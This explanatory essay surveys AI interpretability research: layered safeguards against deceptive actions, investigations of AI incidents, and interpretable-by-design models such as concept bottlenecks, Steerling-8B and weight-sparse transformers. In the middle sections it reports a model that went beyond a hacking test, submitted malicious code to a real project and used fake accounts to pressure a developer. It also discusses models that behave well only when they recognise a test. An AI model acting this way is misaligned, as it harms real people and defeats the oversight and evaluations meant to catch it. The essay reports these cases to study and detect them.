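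Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of deceptive actions, and an internal detector misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only

0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

If the detector misses everything the monitor misses, 20% of harmful actions still get through. A mediocre detector can be worth having, but only if someone has checked where it fails. The detector also adds false alarms. If each safeguard wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the two together could flag up to 2%.

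The other layers have weakened since Nanda wrote this. In May 2025 he thought reading a model's chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability for the early generations of powerful systems. One reader objected that such systems might reason in ways people couldn't observe. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 have since moved toward such reasoning.

### Anthropic's new priorities and the ambitious goal

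Anthropic cites this loss of readable reasoning as one reason for changing its research. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand models fully. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

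Two leading teams have moved away from complete explanations within about a year of each other. This is evidence about what experienced researchers expect to produce results soon, and weaker evidence about what is possible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time and investment. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current research orientations.

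At present, people can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if people could look inside a model well enough, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. A detector trained on known jailbreaks can't do either, although the DeepMind probe did well on the few new ones in its test.

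Others defend the ambitious goal as basic science. One reader of the DeepMind essay argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that researchers who accept only projects likely to prove useful within ten years would have rejected both. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to work this way. But it thinks too many researchers already follow their curiosity, and it recommends that exploratory projects stop after a set time to check whether they have produced anything testable.

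*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge internal methods by whether they beat methods that only use inputs and outputs, they will keep the methods that win, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. AuditBench could have this effect, since it gives no credit for finding out how a hidden behaviour works. But a proxy task can also test understanding directly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept tasks in which researchers make a prediction from an explanation and check whether it fails, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped Texas for California. The two sides mostly disagree about how long a research programme should continue without passing such tests.

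### Investigating what a model did

Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Finding the misbehaviour in the first place has so far depended heavily on reading transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

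A fifth case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it.

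The transcripts show what the model did, but its motives are less clear. It may have thought that the developer was part of the simulation, or it may have known that he was real and carried on. AISI tested this through the model's behavior, by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that suspects a test may not believe the prompt.

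Whether the model believed the prompt is a question about its internal state, and the same question matters for judging later models. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, and that they more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. They disagreed even though Anthropic can read every activation in its models and the two organisations published their analyses together.

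The method used on Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, could help explain why the newer models hold back. If they hold back only because they recognise the test, suppressing that recognition should make the attacks more frequent. If training has changed how they treat real people, it should make little difference. Finding little difference would be harder to trust than finding an increase, since the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern or too little of the right one.

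### How an outside evaluator weighed the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One of its central claims is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all of its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training the models received, and the results of an alignment assessment.

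Four supports are much stronger than one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. The company lists among the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable here, because it could show whether good behaviour in the tests depended on recognising them.

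In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

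That verdict is weak evidence that explanations can already establish a model's safety. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker as models become more capable, so later reports will need better evidence about the models' goals.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. Under an arrangement announced the same month, six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish.

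## What changing the architecture or training adds

A developer who hasn't yet chosen a model can pick one whose explanation is correct by design. Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, such a model need not be less accurate on data in tables, where each input is something like an age or an income. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that uses a person's age, sex and number of prior offences to predict whether they will be arrested within two years.

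An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of mistakes + λ × number of rules

and proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better. With λ = 0.01, a fourth rule would have to reduce the error rate by more than one percentage point to earn its place.

According to Rudin, the list has about the same error rates as COMPAS, whose makers keep the formula secret. Matching COMPAS is a fairly low bar, since ProPublica found that it predicted reoffending correctly only 61% of the time. The comparison suggests that courts gained little from the secret formula, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that complex models do well.

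Rudin is also optimistic for a more general reason. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs draw from this the gloomier conclusion that an explanation of one trained network describes an arbitrary choice among many, since another training run might have produced an equally accurate network that works differently.

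Neither point is enough to make a chatbot readable. People can understand a condition like "more than three prior offences" because someone has already reduced a person's history to a count. A model receives a photograph as pixels, and a short rule about the brightness of pixel 3,017 would explain nothing. Models of images and language have to learn their own useful intermediate quantities, so their designers need another way to make those quantities readable.

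### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a network predict named concepts first and then compute its answer from them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. For an input *x*, the network computes

*c* = φ(*x*)

*y* = ψ(*c*)

where *c* is the list of concept activations and *y* is the answer. The first part, φ, can be a deep network. The second part, ψ, is usually a weighted sum. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and it penalises errors in either.

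Suppose a network grades arthritis in knee X-rays with the formula

severity = 2 × bone spurs + 1 × narrowed joint

and gives one X-ray activations of 0.9 and 0.5. The severity is 2.3, of which bone spurs contribute exactly 1.8. Setting that concept to zero would lower the severity to 0.5, as the formula predicts. LIME also produces a weighted sum, but only as an approximation to the model. Here the sum is the calculation the model performs, so the explanation predicts the effect of changing a concept with no error at all.

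The exactness covers only the last step. The formula doesn't say why φ gave bone spurs 0.9, or whether that number reflects only bone spurs. Suppose the lender adopts a bottleneck with a single concept, "high income". Among high-income applicants, the activation is 0.9 in one district and 0.8 in the other, and the model computes

score = 20 × activation − 16

Applicants in the first district score 2 and those in the second score 0. Every activation is high, so the label looks right. The explanation attributes the whole difference to income, but the postcode, hidden in the decimals, causes it.

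Researchers call this concept leakage. Training encourages it whenever the hidden information improves the model's predictions. One remedy, which Koh and colleagues used, is to train the last step on the true concept labels instead of the network's own activations. If the labels are all 0 or 1, the last step can't learn to use information hidden in the decimals. This lowers accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something important.

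### Thirty-three thousand concepts

A language model needs far more concepts than an X-ray classifier, and nobody could label a trillion words of training text by hand. Guide Labs automated the labeling for Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights that it reported on in 2026. The company used a language model to tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text.

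In one test, people rated how well different names fitted words typical of a concept. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. The ratings are good evidence that the names make sense, but they don't show that the finished model uses each concept as its name suggests.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions. The first two are agreement and validity, which they require of any faithful explanation. The third, coverage, is the minimum share of the output that the explanation must account for. The fourth, nativeness, is that the variables in the explanation help compute the output. The fifth, interpretation, is that each label accurately describes what its variable encodes. They say that a model can meet all five without being understandable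 as a whole.

Steerling-8B's concept layer sits between the top of the transformer and the step that scores each possible token. It splits the transformer's final total, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

Here *k̂* adds up the patterns of the active labelled concepts. The second part, *û*, does the same for roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model developed during training, and ε is whatever remains. Because the scoring step is linear, the score for any token *y* splits in the same way:

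score of *y* = *k̂* · *W*_y + *û* · *W*_y + ε · *W*_y

where *W*_y is the list of weights for that token.

This sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because ε is defined as the remainder. The error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee a perfect match in the same way. The split is informative only if the remainder is small and the labels are right. To keep the remainder small, Guide Labs randomly removed parts of ε during training, so that the model learned not to depend on it.

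By the company's measure, concepts accounted for 89% of the output after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, which can make up as many as 128 of the 160 concepts active on a token, so it doesn't show how much of the output the labelled ones explain. The measure also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers a score. If labelled concepts add 5 to a score, unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for 90% by this measure, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

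There is less evidence on leakage. Early in training, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, much as Koh and colleagues had done. It phased this out so that the model would learn to work from its own predictions, since the true labels aren't available in use. Without the true labels, training again rewards the model for carrying hidden information in the activations, and none of the company's four interpretability measures tests for this directly. One of them tracks the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, which worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning.

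Steerling-8B has a clearer advantage in tests that delete words. It learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so its training included sentences with masked words. Most language models aren't trained to represent a missing word. Guide Labs scores the words with integrated gradients, starting from the mask. But this method also feeds the model blends of the mask and the real word, which it never saw in training. Masking the word and running the model again would be a cleaner test because it avoids these blends.

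### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power to measure the layer's effect on performance. It reports that the penalty was small and did not grow as computing power increased. The interpretability measures improved with scale.

The improvement with scale is probably smaller than it looks. Every model had the same number of concepts, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicapped the smallest models and made the improvement look steeper. A formula fitted to the small models also predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

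At full size, the company compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the average scores:

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning (seven benchmarks, six other models) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 11% |
| After instruction tuning (six benchmarks, five other models) | 33.6 | 45.4 | 26% |

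The first row supports the company's claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers. The second row is less favorable, and it is closer to how people would use the model. Neither row isolates the effect of the concept layer, because the other models were trained on different data. Steerling-8B's training data included little mathematics or code until late in training. An otherwise identical model without the concept layer would be a fairer comparison. The peers also date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would still leave Steerling-8B far behind the best models of late 2026.

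The concept layer didn't make the model easy to control at first, either. The researchers tried to steer it towards a concept by adding that concept's pattern to activations in earlier layers. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Further training on steering raised its score from 1.02 to 1.15, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well the text expresses the concept with how well it reads. Before this extra training, naming the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16.

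All of these results come from Guide Labs' own tests, and they concern only the end of the computation. The transformer below the concept layer is as opaque as any other. If Steerling-8B answered 36 + 59 correctly, the concept layer might show that an arithmetic concept raised the score of "95", but not how the model worked out the sum. An auditor looking for code that becomes vulnerable in 2024 would have a similar problem, because the cause could lie in the transformer and reach the output through unlabelled concepts or the remainder.

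### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable by limiting its connections, since a neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

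The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts next. Deleting the few parts in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

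The best evidence comes from a circuit for closing lists, which let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. If the threshold were 0.1, the model would close the longer nested list as if it were a simple one. The model did fail on long lists, as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

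Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but less capable. Adding neurons without adding connections improves both readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. In an online comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the computing requirement "terrible". He also considers having to train a special model a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

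### A readable circuit can still be wrong

Even in a sparse model, the search for a circuit can go wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and found that sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The model had never learned this task, so the search must have created the behaviour by choosing which parts to delete.

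Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged…", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences used for the search, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

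Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set deleted parts to zero, whereas the OpenAI team had replaced them with averages. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but the circuit for Drori's simplest task would then have about 100 parts instead of 10.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. According to one rule, the weight mattered at the Python words "import" and "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied.

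Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 0.009 of that rise, and restoring it everywhere else removes only 0.001, the rule scores 0.9. To pass, a rule had to reliably score at least 0.75 on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

Sparsity helps, but most of the surviving weights had no reliable description. Some may have roles that these rules couldn't express, since the rules referred only to nearby tokens. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

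### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other designs keep the connections but let only a few neurons be active at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active on a token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, versus 61% for an ordinary model (guessing would give 50%). The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the ordinary one. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover at least 95% of the sparse model's confidence in its answer.

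This model is also useful for testing post-hoc tools, because the patterns its neurons write are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and compared the patterns each found with the true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, so even the transcoder recovered the true patterns only partially.

It may be possible to make a network somewhat easier to interpret without making it perform worse. Many large language models already use the mixture-of-experts design to save computing power. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in these models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary ones, and that the difference grows as the router selects fewer experts. In *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its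 nonlinear function. In models of up to four billion weights, this design predicted text better than ordinary layers for the same computing power. The evidence that people can interpret the result is much weaker, since it comes from a case study of one small model.

### What the design settles

None of these designs removes the need for testing, but they leave different things to test:

| Design | What holds by design | What still needs checking |
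|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | The rules are the whole model | Whether the rules reflect real causes |
| Concept bottleneck with a weighted sum | Each concept's exact contribution to the output | What each concept encodes, and how the network computed it |
| Steerling-8B | The exact split into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder; training on masked words | The same, plus the meaning of the unlabelled concepts and the remainder |
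| Weight-sparse transformer | Few connections between parts | What the parts do, and which circuit produces a behaviour |

Only the rule list gives the borrower, the engineer and the auditor a full account of the model. In the other designs, finding out how the network computed its answer still requires methods like patching, with the same risks of redundancy and unnatural activations, although there should be fewer parts to search.

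A company can't give an existing model these advantages just by attaching a concept layer. It could train one on the frozen model's final activations, and a remainder term would make the sum exact. But the original training would not have encouraged the model to rely on the labelled concepts or to treat a masked word as missing. The remainder might be large, and the explanation would still be post-hoc and need checking. Fine-tuning the model as well could help, though Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from that than from building the concepts in from the start. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute even for a small model (the main training run for Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours), and it would produce a different model from the one people wanted explained.

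Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside a frozen ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then edited an interpretable part of the sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to the ordinary model. When they switched the sparse model's signal from a double to a single quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single one. A second edit, meant to make the model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect.

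Both tests used a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. A bridged sparse model is also a replacement network, like a transcoder, so a circuit found in it might exist only in the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridges only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.
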